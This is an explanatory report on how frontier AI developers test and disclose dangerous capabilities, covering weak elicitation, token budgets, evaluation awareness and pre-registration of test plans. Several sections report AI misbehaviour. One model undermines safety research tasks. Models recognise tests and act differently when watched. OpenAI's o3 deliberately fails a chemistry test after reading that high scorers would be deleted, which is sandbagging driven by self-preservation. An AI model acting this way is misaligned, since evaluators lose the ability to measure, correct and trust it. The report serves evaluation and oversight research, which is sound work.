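The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of its 37 indicators records which dangerous capability evaluations each company had published for its flagship model, and how the company ran them. Members of a panel of seven experts then graded each company's risk assessment as a whole, including outside testing and rewards for people who find security flaws.

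| Published tests for | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) | Z.ai (GLM-5) | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One score, not used to assess risk | No |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
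| Scheming and misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Risk assessment grade** | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | F | F |

Meta's reporting improved the most. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned tests for biological and chemical risk but gave no details of their methods or scope. Meta's later report on Muse Spark covers the methods and results at length. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published almost nothing on dangerous capabilities by late 2025, and by June 2026 they had published nothing on those of their newer flagship models.

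The leading companies' conclusions have also changed, which partly answers the mid-2025 criticism. Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for known weapons, and applied stronger protections. These companies now ask readers to accept that the safeguards work, rather than that a model with expert-level scores lacks the capability, so the post-mitigation results matter more than they did.

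Developers still claim that their models are below higher thresholds, such as the ability to help create novel weapons. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 against its "Critical" biological threshold by comparing its results on the most relevant tests with numerical limits set in advance, which is closer to what critics had wanted. Anthropic relied partly on judgement when it concluded that Opus 4.7 couldn't automate its AI research. It based the decision on the trend in a capability index and on how staff used the model, rather than on task scores. Readers know which evidence Anthropic used, but they can't check a judgement that depends on internal experience.

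No company published a human uplift trial for its flagship model in the index. Anthropic had run such trials for its previous model, Opus 4.6. A trial that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work.

The table of published tests is more reliable than the grades, because the panel applied no fixed weights and the Future of Life Institute has its own views on how companies should behave. Even the factual entries can contain mistakes. The late-2025 edition listed comparisons to human experts in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Reed and colleagues had looked for such comparisons and found none. The Institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice.

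### Bad news under a reassuring headline

A developer can publish a worrying result and still make it easy to miss. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked for this in a report that Anthropic released in June 2026. They compared the report with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

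In their clearest example, AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads and at handling self-harm risks. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but Simula argues that the company did so quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines. This criticism is about emphasis, and readers can reasonably disagree about it. The sevenfold increase also needs to be read alongside the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would mean something very different from a rise from 10% to 70%.

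The researchers also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. Some depended on private test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to customers. The researchers found similar limits in the reports from OpenAI and Google. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. But Anthropic had stopped providing some of the details about contamination that it used to include.

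Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. This makes independent checks harder, because an outsider who gets a lower score than Anthropic may not know whether the cause was worse prompts or the safeguard.

### Which omissions outsiders can document

Every report that these researchers examined closely had gaps. Most gaps have several possible explanations, and the studies do not prove that any developer left out a result because of what it showed.

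Some omissions leave a trace that anyone can check:

- **A test without a score.** Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 said that the model generally did better than its predecessor on three simulated networks, but gave no score for them.
- **Part of a test.** Google left out two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, when it assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro. It explained that those tasks needed internet access.
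- **A different version.** Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests. It disclosed this and described the changes.
- **A late result.** OpenAI said that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.
- **A missing report or section.** DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had published no dangerous capability results for their flagship models by June 2026.

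Several of these examples are known only because the developer disclosed them. A company that describes its changes to a model gives critics more evidence than one that doesn't mention them, so counting documented omissions can make the more open company look worse.

Readers can only suspect other omissions. A developer might run a test five times and report only one run, or drop a test after an alarming result, without disclosing it. Comparing successive reports can show that a test has disappeared, but not why. For example, OpenAI's reports have not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has stopped running such trials or stopped publishing them.

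Nobody knows how often developers hide dangerous capability results because of what the results show. McCaslin and colleagues noted that companies had tried several model variants to get a better score on general benchmarks. They said the same might happen in safety testing in future, but gave no confirmed case.

### Why developers withhold details

Developers sometimes explain why they withhold information. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing key information about its evaluations but not sensitive details. However, researchers supply the explanations for many of the gaps, and Reed and colleagues offer theirs only as possibilities.

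The most serious reason for leaving out details is that they could help an attacker. A question about modifying a pathogen may contain dangerous information, and a good answer certainly would. But a developer can black out the name of the pathogen and the steps in the answer and still show how hard the question is. OpenAI did something similar with a biological test in 2024.

Developers have a reason to keep most test questions private, because later models may see published questions in training and score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single sample question carries much less risk and would have answered the main objection to Anthropic's 33-question test.

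Prompts, tools and other elicitation methods may be trade secrets, and publishing them could help people misuse the model. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer show the full details to an independent body, which could then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. Readers would have to trust that body, but they would no longer rely only on the developer's word. Bowen and colleagues similarly propose that the developer publish at least whether the model crossed each threshold and give the full results to a government institute. They also acknowledge that creating a version of the model for testing that has no safeguards can be a security risk, because someone might steal it.

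Developers are often short of time. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams testing models and writing reports under intense commercial pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. They designed STREAM with this pressure in mind, and found that developers could meet many of its criteria in a few sentences.

Secrecy is a plausible reason for leaving out a prompt or a pathogen's name, but a poor reason for leaving out the number of runs, the margin of error or the average human score, which would rarely help an attacker or a competitor. Lack of time might explain why a developer has no human comparison, but a developer that publishes an average score must already know how many runs it averaged.

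## Tests that were too weak to find the capability

A developer can publish every result and still understate what a model can do if nobody ran the strongest test. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws in a set of hacking tasks. Other researchers then gave the same model better agent software, which supplies a model's tools and feeds the results back to it. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts.

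The 5% was a true result from a weak test. Weak testing is harder for outsiders to detect than a hidden result, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. It can also happen without bad intent, since a developer short of time or money will tend to test weakly, and the resulting low score happens to benefit the developer.

### How a test ends up weak

In guidance for evaluators, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which an evaluator could easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. If a tool crashes or a prompt is unclear, the evaluator should fix the problem and rerun the task. A report that gives only the final score doesn't show how many spurious failures are still counted in that score.

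METR also advises evaluators to use the highest-performing version of a model, or to justify testing only some versions. Tests of an early version can miss a capability, as AISI found when a later version of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range.

Evaluators can also mistake refusals for inability. Suppose a model solves 15 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 45 and refuses the other 40. It scores 15%, but if it had attempted the tasks it refused, it could have scored anywhere from 15% to 55%. If the threshold is 25%, this test can't show whether the model reaches it. Testing the model before safety mitigations are applied removes most of this uncertainty, if the evaluator counts any refusals that remain.

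A short testing window makes these problems worse because evaluators have less time to fix tools, repeat attempts or test the finished model. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, argues that outside evaluators currently lack the time and access to test frontier models rigorously. Human uplift trials, which are among the most informative tests, are hard to complete before a release.

### What a larger budget finds

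Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, all at AISI, measured the effect of raising that limit. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models five tests, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. The models were told whether each answer was right in only one condition.

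| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

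The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks. The scoring was also generous, because it credited a run with its best answer. Someone who can't tell which of a model's ten answers is right gains less, though a hacker usually can tell by checking whether the attack works.

Models do much better on hacking tests when they have larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one model's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a limit cuts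 them off first. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A test with a small token budget can miss that a model has crossed a threshold. AISI found that success rates rise by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On that pattern, each doubling adds about 5.4 points, so the model would score 17.5% with 10 million tokens and pass 25% at about 26 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could publish every run and still wrongly conclude that the model was below a 25% threshold.

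Cost is a weak reason to set a small token budget for tasks like these. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600.

### Better software, and when it makes no difference

Changing the agent software can matter as much as the budget. *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its leaderboard's page on Anthropic's *Claude Code* lists a score of 78% for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly double the model's score with the benchmark maintainers' own software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62% with more.

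Other comparisons found little difference in performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the companies' specialised coding software with METR's general-purpose programs. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed its estimated time horizon. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, although the number of tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold.

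Readers therefore can't add a standard correction to a published score. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, weak tests are especially likely to understate hacking ability. None of these studies measured the effect on biological or chemical weapons tasks, and most of the evidence on token budgets comes from AISI alone.

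### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic so far depends on the model trying to do well, and a model that recognises it is being tested might not. O'Brien reports that in AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting such disclosures gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it in its visible reasoning.

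Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this awareness, gives the examples of a model that behaves well because it is being tested and one that behaves badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI-controlled robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. The episodes could have differed in other ways, so the suspicion may not have caused the difference, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model considered that the test might reward a refusal, decided that it was probably meant to do the task, and went ahead.

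Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, not whether they hide abilities. O'Brien describes one exception, a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. After reading that high-scoring models would be deleted, OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it. This shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not how often models do so in ordinary capability tests.

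Even so, the possibility that a model recognised the test weakens any claim that it can't do the task, because the evaluator can't tell whether it was unable to or held back. Running more attempts doesn't solve this, just as it doesn't help when a tool is broken.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose that evaluators restrict their claims when a model may behave differently under test. For any behaviour, they define the differential as

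ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of the behaviour in settings that resemble a test and P_D is the rate in settings that resemble ordinary use. An average across both settings can't reveal the difference. If half the runs take place in each, a model that always succeeds in the test-like setting and never in the other scores 50%. So does a model that succeeds half the time in both.

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme at most 10% of the time in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25%, and the claim is false even though the test appeared to support it.

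If a model may have recognised a test, the claim that it can do something still holds for the test conditions, but a claim about how often it will do so in use becomes weaker. A developer that has claimed the rate in use stays below a threshold should withdraw that claim if evidence indicates that testing suppresses the behaviour enough to hide a breach. If nobody can estimate how much the behaviour differs between testing and use, the developer should treat the claim as weakened and state what evidence would settle it. The claim "the model cannot do this" would become "the model did not do this in settings that it may have recognised as tests".

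To estimate the differential, an auditor repeats the test tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that this is sometimes impossible, because some tasks exist only as tests. This problem is probably common for weapons tasks, which have few ordinary equivalents. Vishwarupe and colleagues also warn that a developer who alone decides what counts as ordinary use could approve whatever it already intended to do.

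The proposed method has not yet produced a measurement. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran no models. They applied the method to incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had published, none of which included the matched comparison needed to calculate the differential. They acknowledge that companies disclose such evidence strategically and that their analysis inherits any selection bias in it. The analysis could not include incidents that the companies kept private.

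### What a report should state about effort

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited is only a claim about one test configuration. Readers need several facts to judge how much effort went into a test that produced a low score, and the developer could easily publish them.

| What the report should state | What a reader can judge from it |
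|---|---|
| Attempts per task, and how many succeeded | How high the true success rate could still be |
| Limits on tokens, time and money, and how many runs reached them | Whether the model failed or ran out of budget |
| Tools, agent software and type of prompt | Whether a user could easily have a better set-up |
| Refusals, counted separately from failures | How far the score might rise without them |
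| Model version, and the staff time spent on testing | Whether an attacker could put in more effort on a better version |
| Gain from the last improvement tried | Whether the score was still rising when testing stopped |

McFadyen and colleagues give a simple way to calculate that last gain for token budgets:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2.

The gain, g, is the number of percentage points a score rises for each tenfold increase in tokens. A gain below 1 is treated as nearly flat. If a score rises from 20% to 22% over the final doubling of tokens, g is about 6.6 and the test stopped too early. All ten models that AISI ran on its short hacking tasks still had gains above 1 at 50 million tokens, so even with that many tokens the tests gave only lower bounds on capability. A flat curve is better evidence of a capability limit but doesn't prove one, because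 a time limit or poor handling of a model's memory can also flatten the curve.

AISI found in March 2026 that some organisations reported their budget limits, but the practice was not yet consistent. Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer for some of this information. For example, METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

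*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the checklist that AISI's researchers follow. They set a baseline, run a pilot and record which attempted improvements worked and which failed. If developers also published the failed attempts, readers could see that the evaluators had looked for a better method and not found one.

### How much effort is enough

Testers can always try another way to elicit a capability, so Barnett and Thiergart are right to object to the unqualified claim that a model "cannot" do something. But they allow an exception for misuse, which a developer deciding whether to release a model can try to meet by matching its testing effort to that of a specified kind of attacker.

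*When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the example of a test team with 100 full-time contractors. The team would probably be larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to seek dangerous help from the model. If the team can't get that help, lone terrorists probably can't either. AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

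Some current tests use less compute or engineering effort than even a modest attacker could. An amateur can afford a $10 run with 50 million tokens, so a test limited to 2.5 million doesn't represent an amateur attack. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that METR's main study of time horizons spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning agent software for two of its models, and less on the rest. METR treats the resulting time horizons as lower bounds, but a developer who used them to rule out misuse would be assuming that attackers spend no more effort than METR did. One skilled person working for six months would put in about ten times as much.

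Attackers can also modify the model or its software. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that computing equal to eight hours on one high-end AI chip was enough to improve a hacking agent significantly. It recommends that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and other test settings until the results stop improving.

A test matched to an attacker's abilities goes out of date as better methods spread. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test and add safeguards, but one that has published the weights can't take them back. State attackers are a problem even for a model on private servers because the best information about their abilities is classified, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. And when the worry is that the model itself will act dangerously, evaluators need to do more than outmatch human attackers, because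 the model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out.

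## Fixing the test plan before the results are known

An evaluator who has already seen a low score can easily find reasons to call the test thorough. Pre-registration removes some of that freedom by having the evaluator record the tests, scoring rules and planned analysis in a dated, unalterable form before any results exist. This matters more for AI models than for most experimental subjects because experiments on them are so easy to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that a researcher can combine prompts, models, settings and scoring code in a vast number of ways, while papers typically report one combination. It warns that searching among the combinations can become routine and largely invisible.

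### Writing the plan

The evaluator starts the plan with a claim that a result could contradict, such as "the model solves fewer than 25% of these tasks" rather than "we will assess hacking risk." The evaluator then specifies the exact model version and whether its safeguards are on, since a product name alone would let the developer choose among versions later. The plan also lists the tasks and sets the elicitation budget, which covers attempts, tokens, tools and staff time.

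The scoring rule has to cover cases such as refusals, crashes, and the kind of cheating that left METR with three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The plan also states what score would trigger stronger safeguards, when testing will stop, and which statistical test the evaluator will use.

The evaluator then deposits the plan with a service, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, that stamps the date and keeps the original. The evaluator logs every later change, the reason for it, and whether anyone had seen results by then.

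A short registration for an invented hacking test might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M solves fewer than 25% of tasks of this kind within five attempts |
| Model version | Checkpoint of 3 March, without refusal training or output filters |
| Practice | 15 staff-days on 20 separate tasks, using any method; the set-up is then final |
| Tasks | 50 capture-the-flag tasks, drawn from a private pool by a public random number due the day after deposit |
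| Elicitation budget | Five attempts per task, 50 million tokens per attempt, agent software from the practice phase |
| Scoring | A task counts as solved if any attempt finds the hidden text; a task the model refuses also counts as solved; one rerun after a crash |
| Threshold | 7 or fewer solved: claim supported. 8 or more: stronger safeguards apply |
| Stopping rule | All 250 attempts, with no look at the scores before the end |
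| Analysis | One-sided exact binomial test at the 5% level; all counts published |
| Deposit | OSF, 10 March; public on the day of the model's release |
| Deviations | Logged with date, reason and whether anyone had seen scores |

The cut-off of 7 comes from the binomial distribution. A model with a true rate of 25% would solve 7 or fewer of 50 tasks less than 5% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 10% would solve 8 or more about 12% of the time, and so get safeguards that it doesn't need. The developer can work out this false-alarm rate before running anything, and add tasks if 12% seems too high. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, the 250 attempts would cost about $2,500.

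Deviations don't ruin a registered test if readers can see them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of an AI research agent, the researchers registered five runs and promised to report every run they started. After seeing the results of three, they decided to include an earlier pilot run and ended the series one run early. They reported this as a deviation, so a reader can set the pilot aside. But a log of changes can grow too long for most readers to check. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists 147 amendments to its registered plan, although it also flags those that affect a hypothesis where they are relevant.

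### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* sets out what Carro, Burnell and colleagues believe is the first step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, with pre-registration built in. Its six phases are goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase and completes the registration at the end of the sixth, with a final report that explains every deviation. Pilot runs come after registration, in the fourth phase, and the evaluator records any changes they prompt. The evaluator can make the registration public or share it only with a trusted outside body, which would suit tests of weapons-related capabilities.

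The protocol separates a project's purpose from its technical objectives, because evaluators often decide what to measure without stating why. Even in red teaming, Carro and colleagues want evaluators to estimate a risk from the probability and impact of the problems they find, not just find as many as possible.

Nobody has yet shown that PREP-Eval makes results more reliable. Its six worked examples cover five existing studies and one hypothetical case, and none is a test for weapons or hacking capabilities. Carro and colleagues say that the protocol is unsuitable for very short timelines and purely exploratory work, and that human uplift trials may need a different one. Developers often test frontier models hurriedly just before release, but they could write most of the plan while the model is still in training. Carro and colleagues report that AISI has said it uses pre-registration to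 speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

An evaluator can also bias a test while building it, for example by dropping tasks that an early version of the model solves. *Evaluation Cards* therefore includes a checklist item on whether the people who built a test publicly registered its design beforehand, including their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks.

### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

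A registered plan can be perfectly honest and still test the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions that connect a test to a conclusion about safety, with a justification for each, and that outside experts review them. For an existing model, they list three:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
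- A model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous task either.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

In the sample registration, the second assumption would be that a model that can't solve capture-the-flag tasks can't break into a real network. If there's a way to break in without the skills those tasks test, a low score doesn't show that the model can't do it. Claims about future models need seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous capability does.

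Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They doubt that anyone can currently justify the third assumption for a model that might act dangerously by itself, so this rule would stop much frontier development now, a far bigger step than better reporting. Even without that rule, a developer could add a page of assumptions to each registration, and readers would learn which ones it couldn't defend.

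### Can anyone plan a discovery?

The main objection to pre-registration is that finding a capability is exploratory work. A good evaluator notices that the model nearly succeeded, gives it a different tool, and discovers an attack that nobody had thought to list. A fixed plan might rule out changing the tool, which a real attacker would be free to do.

Carro and colleagues reply that a registration doesn't restrict what evaluators do, but only shows which decisions they made in advance and which they made later. This reply works well for successes, because a valid success counts however the evaluator found it. An unplanned success therefore belongs in the report, labeled "exploratory" and preferably after a repeat. A plan made in advance matters much more for claims about success rates, and above all for claims that a model stayed below a threshold.

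The sample registration therefore has a practice phase, in which the evaluators can try anything on tasks that won't count towards the score. Fixing the practice budget in advance prevents them from stopping early because the scores are convenient. But the budget may run out while scores are still rising, so the plan could require practice to continue until the latest doubling of the token budget adds less than, say, one percentage point to the score.

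The objection still holds for dangers nobody has imagined, because nobody can register a test for them. So open-ended searching has to continue alongside registered tests.

### Committing to a secret plan

Evaluators often can't publish a plan in advance because it might contain dangerous details, or because the developer might train the model on the test questions. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan lets them commit to it without revealing it.

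A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Write the plan and generate a long random string, r.
2. Compute c = H(r + plan), where H is the hash function and + means joining the two texts.
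3. Publish c somewhere that records the date.
4. After the test, reveal r and the plan, so that anyone can recompute c and check that it matches.

The random string r prevents guessing. Suppose the secret were only a whole-number threshold from 1% to 100%. Without r, an outsider could hash all hundred possibilities and see which one matched.

The same method works for test questions. The evaluator can hash each question separately, with its own random string, and publish the list of hashes. They can later reveal one question and prove that it was in the original set, while keeping the rest secret. Anthropic could have done this with its private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. If the plan is too sensitive to publish afterwards, the evaluator could give it to a government institute to confirm that it matches the published hash.

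Researchers already use hashes in ordinary AI studies. For one of its studies, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the beginning of the plan's SHA-256 hash. The researchers deposited the plan on OSF, with a time stamp of 07:23 on 3 November 2026, and kept it private under an embargo.

A matching hash proves that the plan existed on that date and hasn't changed, but not that the evaluator followed it or that it was the only plan. Someone could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that turned out well. Registries partly prevent this with ordinary registrations. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes every registration public once its embargo ends. A register that lists every test would offer stronger protection.

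### Plans written after private trial runs

A date stamp shows when someone deposited a plan but not what they already knew. A developer could test a model privately, find a set-up that gives a low score, and then register that set-up as if it were new. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration". They suggest that public feedback on the plan discourages this, because a reviewer may ask for a change that someone who has already finished the test can't make without starting again.

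This does less damage if the registered test uses new tasks. In the earlier example, a model with a true success rate of 30% had a lowest score of about 20% in ten runs. If the developer registers that run's set-up and tests the model again on new tasks, the new score will be about 30% on average, which is over the threshold. If the developer also registers that run's tasks, much of the luck that lowered its score may carry over. The sample registration therefore has the tasks chosen by a random number generated after the deposit.

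Fresh tasks don't help if the set-up is poor. A developer that privately finds that a plain prompt keeps the score at 15% can register that prompt, and the model will score low on the fresh tasks too. Outsiders can detect the problem only if they can judge the set-up themselves or check the developer's records for unregistered runs.

### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter form of pre-registration for studies that use a language model as a measuring tool, for example to classify documents. Such studies are easy to "p-hack", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Ordinary pre-registration offers little protection because the model is already available, so the researcher can try many analyses before registering one. Under the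 proposed protocol, the researcher develops the method on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

They tested this on two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by humans, as human-written or AI-written. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer only about half the time. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models from four companies. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

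On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed for the reviews and 32 of 44 failed for the diaries. The researchers also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, before the release of Grok 4.20, the model that would decide its result. Of the seven set-ups that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 42% to nearly 100%.

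Chance could explain most of the diary result. A model that guessed at random would pick the later day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. If every model guessed, about 69% of the apparent hacks would fail on the next model, close to the observed 73%. The protocol clearly removes lucky results, which are what p-hacking exploits, but the diary result is little evidence about set-ups that truly bias a model. The reviews are better evidence, because three set-ups led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label 11% to 13% of the human reviews as AI-written, and all three gave 0% on the next model with usable answers.

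Thomas and colleagues found that at least 60% of hacks still failed when the researcher chose the set-up strategically. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days. Their protocol detected real effects about as well as repeating the measurement on the same model did. Waiting for a newer model without registering wouldn't give the same protection, because the researcher could then search for a hack on the new model. Four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues' registration had at least one hack.

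For dangerous capability tests, registering a plan in advance works best for outside evaluators who get no early access. They could register a plan now and run it on whatever a company releases next. A developer has its own models long before release, so it would have to register before the first usable version existed. Outsiders would have to trust the developer about when that was.

Registering a fixed prompt creates a further problem when the test is meant to measure the model itself. If misleading prompts often fail to carry over from one model to the next, good prompts may too. A prompt that brings out the full hacking ability of today's model could work poorly on its successor, and the registered test would then understate the danger. Evaluators could avoid this by registering the method and budget for finding a prompt instead of the prompt itself.

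### What registration did in medicine

Medicine has used registration for much longer than AI has. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, the year the US trial register ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

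The drop is large, and would be expected if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. But comparing two periods can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit. Null results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 such trials, of which 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration plausibly caused some of the fall that Kaplan and Irvin found, but their data can't show how much.

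Researchers also sometimes register one outcome and publish another. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found discrepancies in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials. They could assess the effect of the discrepancy in 23 of these, and in 19 of those 23 it favoured a statistically significant result. Registration is little use unless someone compares the registered outcomes with the published report.

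Medical researchers are usually tempted to find an effect, but a developer that wants to release a model usually hopes to find none. Honest registration of dangerous capability tests might therefore increase the number of alarming results.

### A registered trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory skills was registered in advance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete five harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a nonprofit, and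 the trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers registered the trial before participants started work. They registered the full statistical plan later, while the trial was under way, and made several changes that they disclose in the paper:

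| Registered or original rule | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion z-test | Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts | Before unblinding |
| Virus production: at least 100 billion genome copies per millilitre | At least 20 billion | After the laboratory work, before unblinding |
| Intermediate DNA milestone: 5 micrograms | 1 microgram | Before the first sample |
| No intermediate milestone for using a pipette | Milestone added | Day 2 |

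The lower threshold for virus production matters most, because it affects the primary outcome. Changing a pass mark after the work is finished would normally be a serious warning sign, but the researchers and analysts were still "blinded", meaning that they didn't know which participants had used AI. They could see that few people were succeeding but not which group a lower pass mark would help. Blinding therefore gave much of the protection against a biased change that setting the threshold earlier would have given. The researchers also assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, at times fixed in the registration, so nobody could repeat the draw until it suited them.

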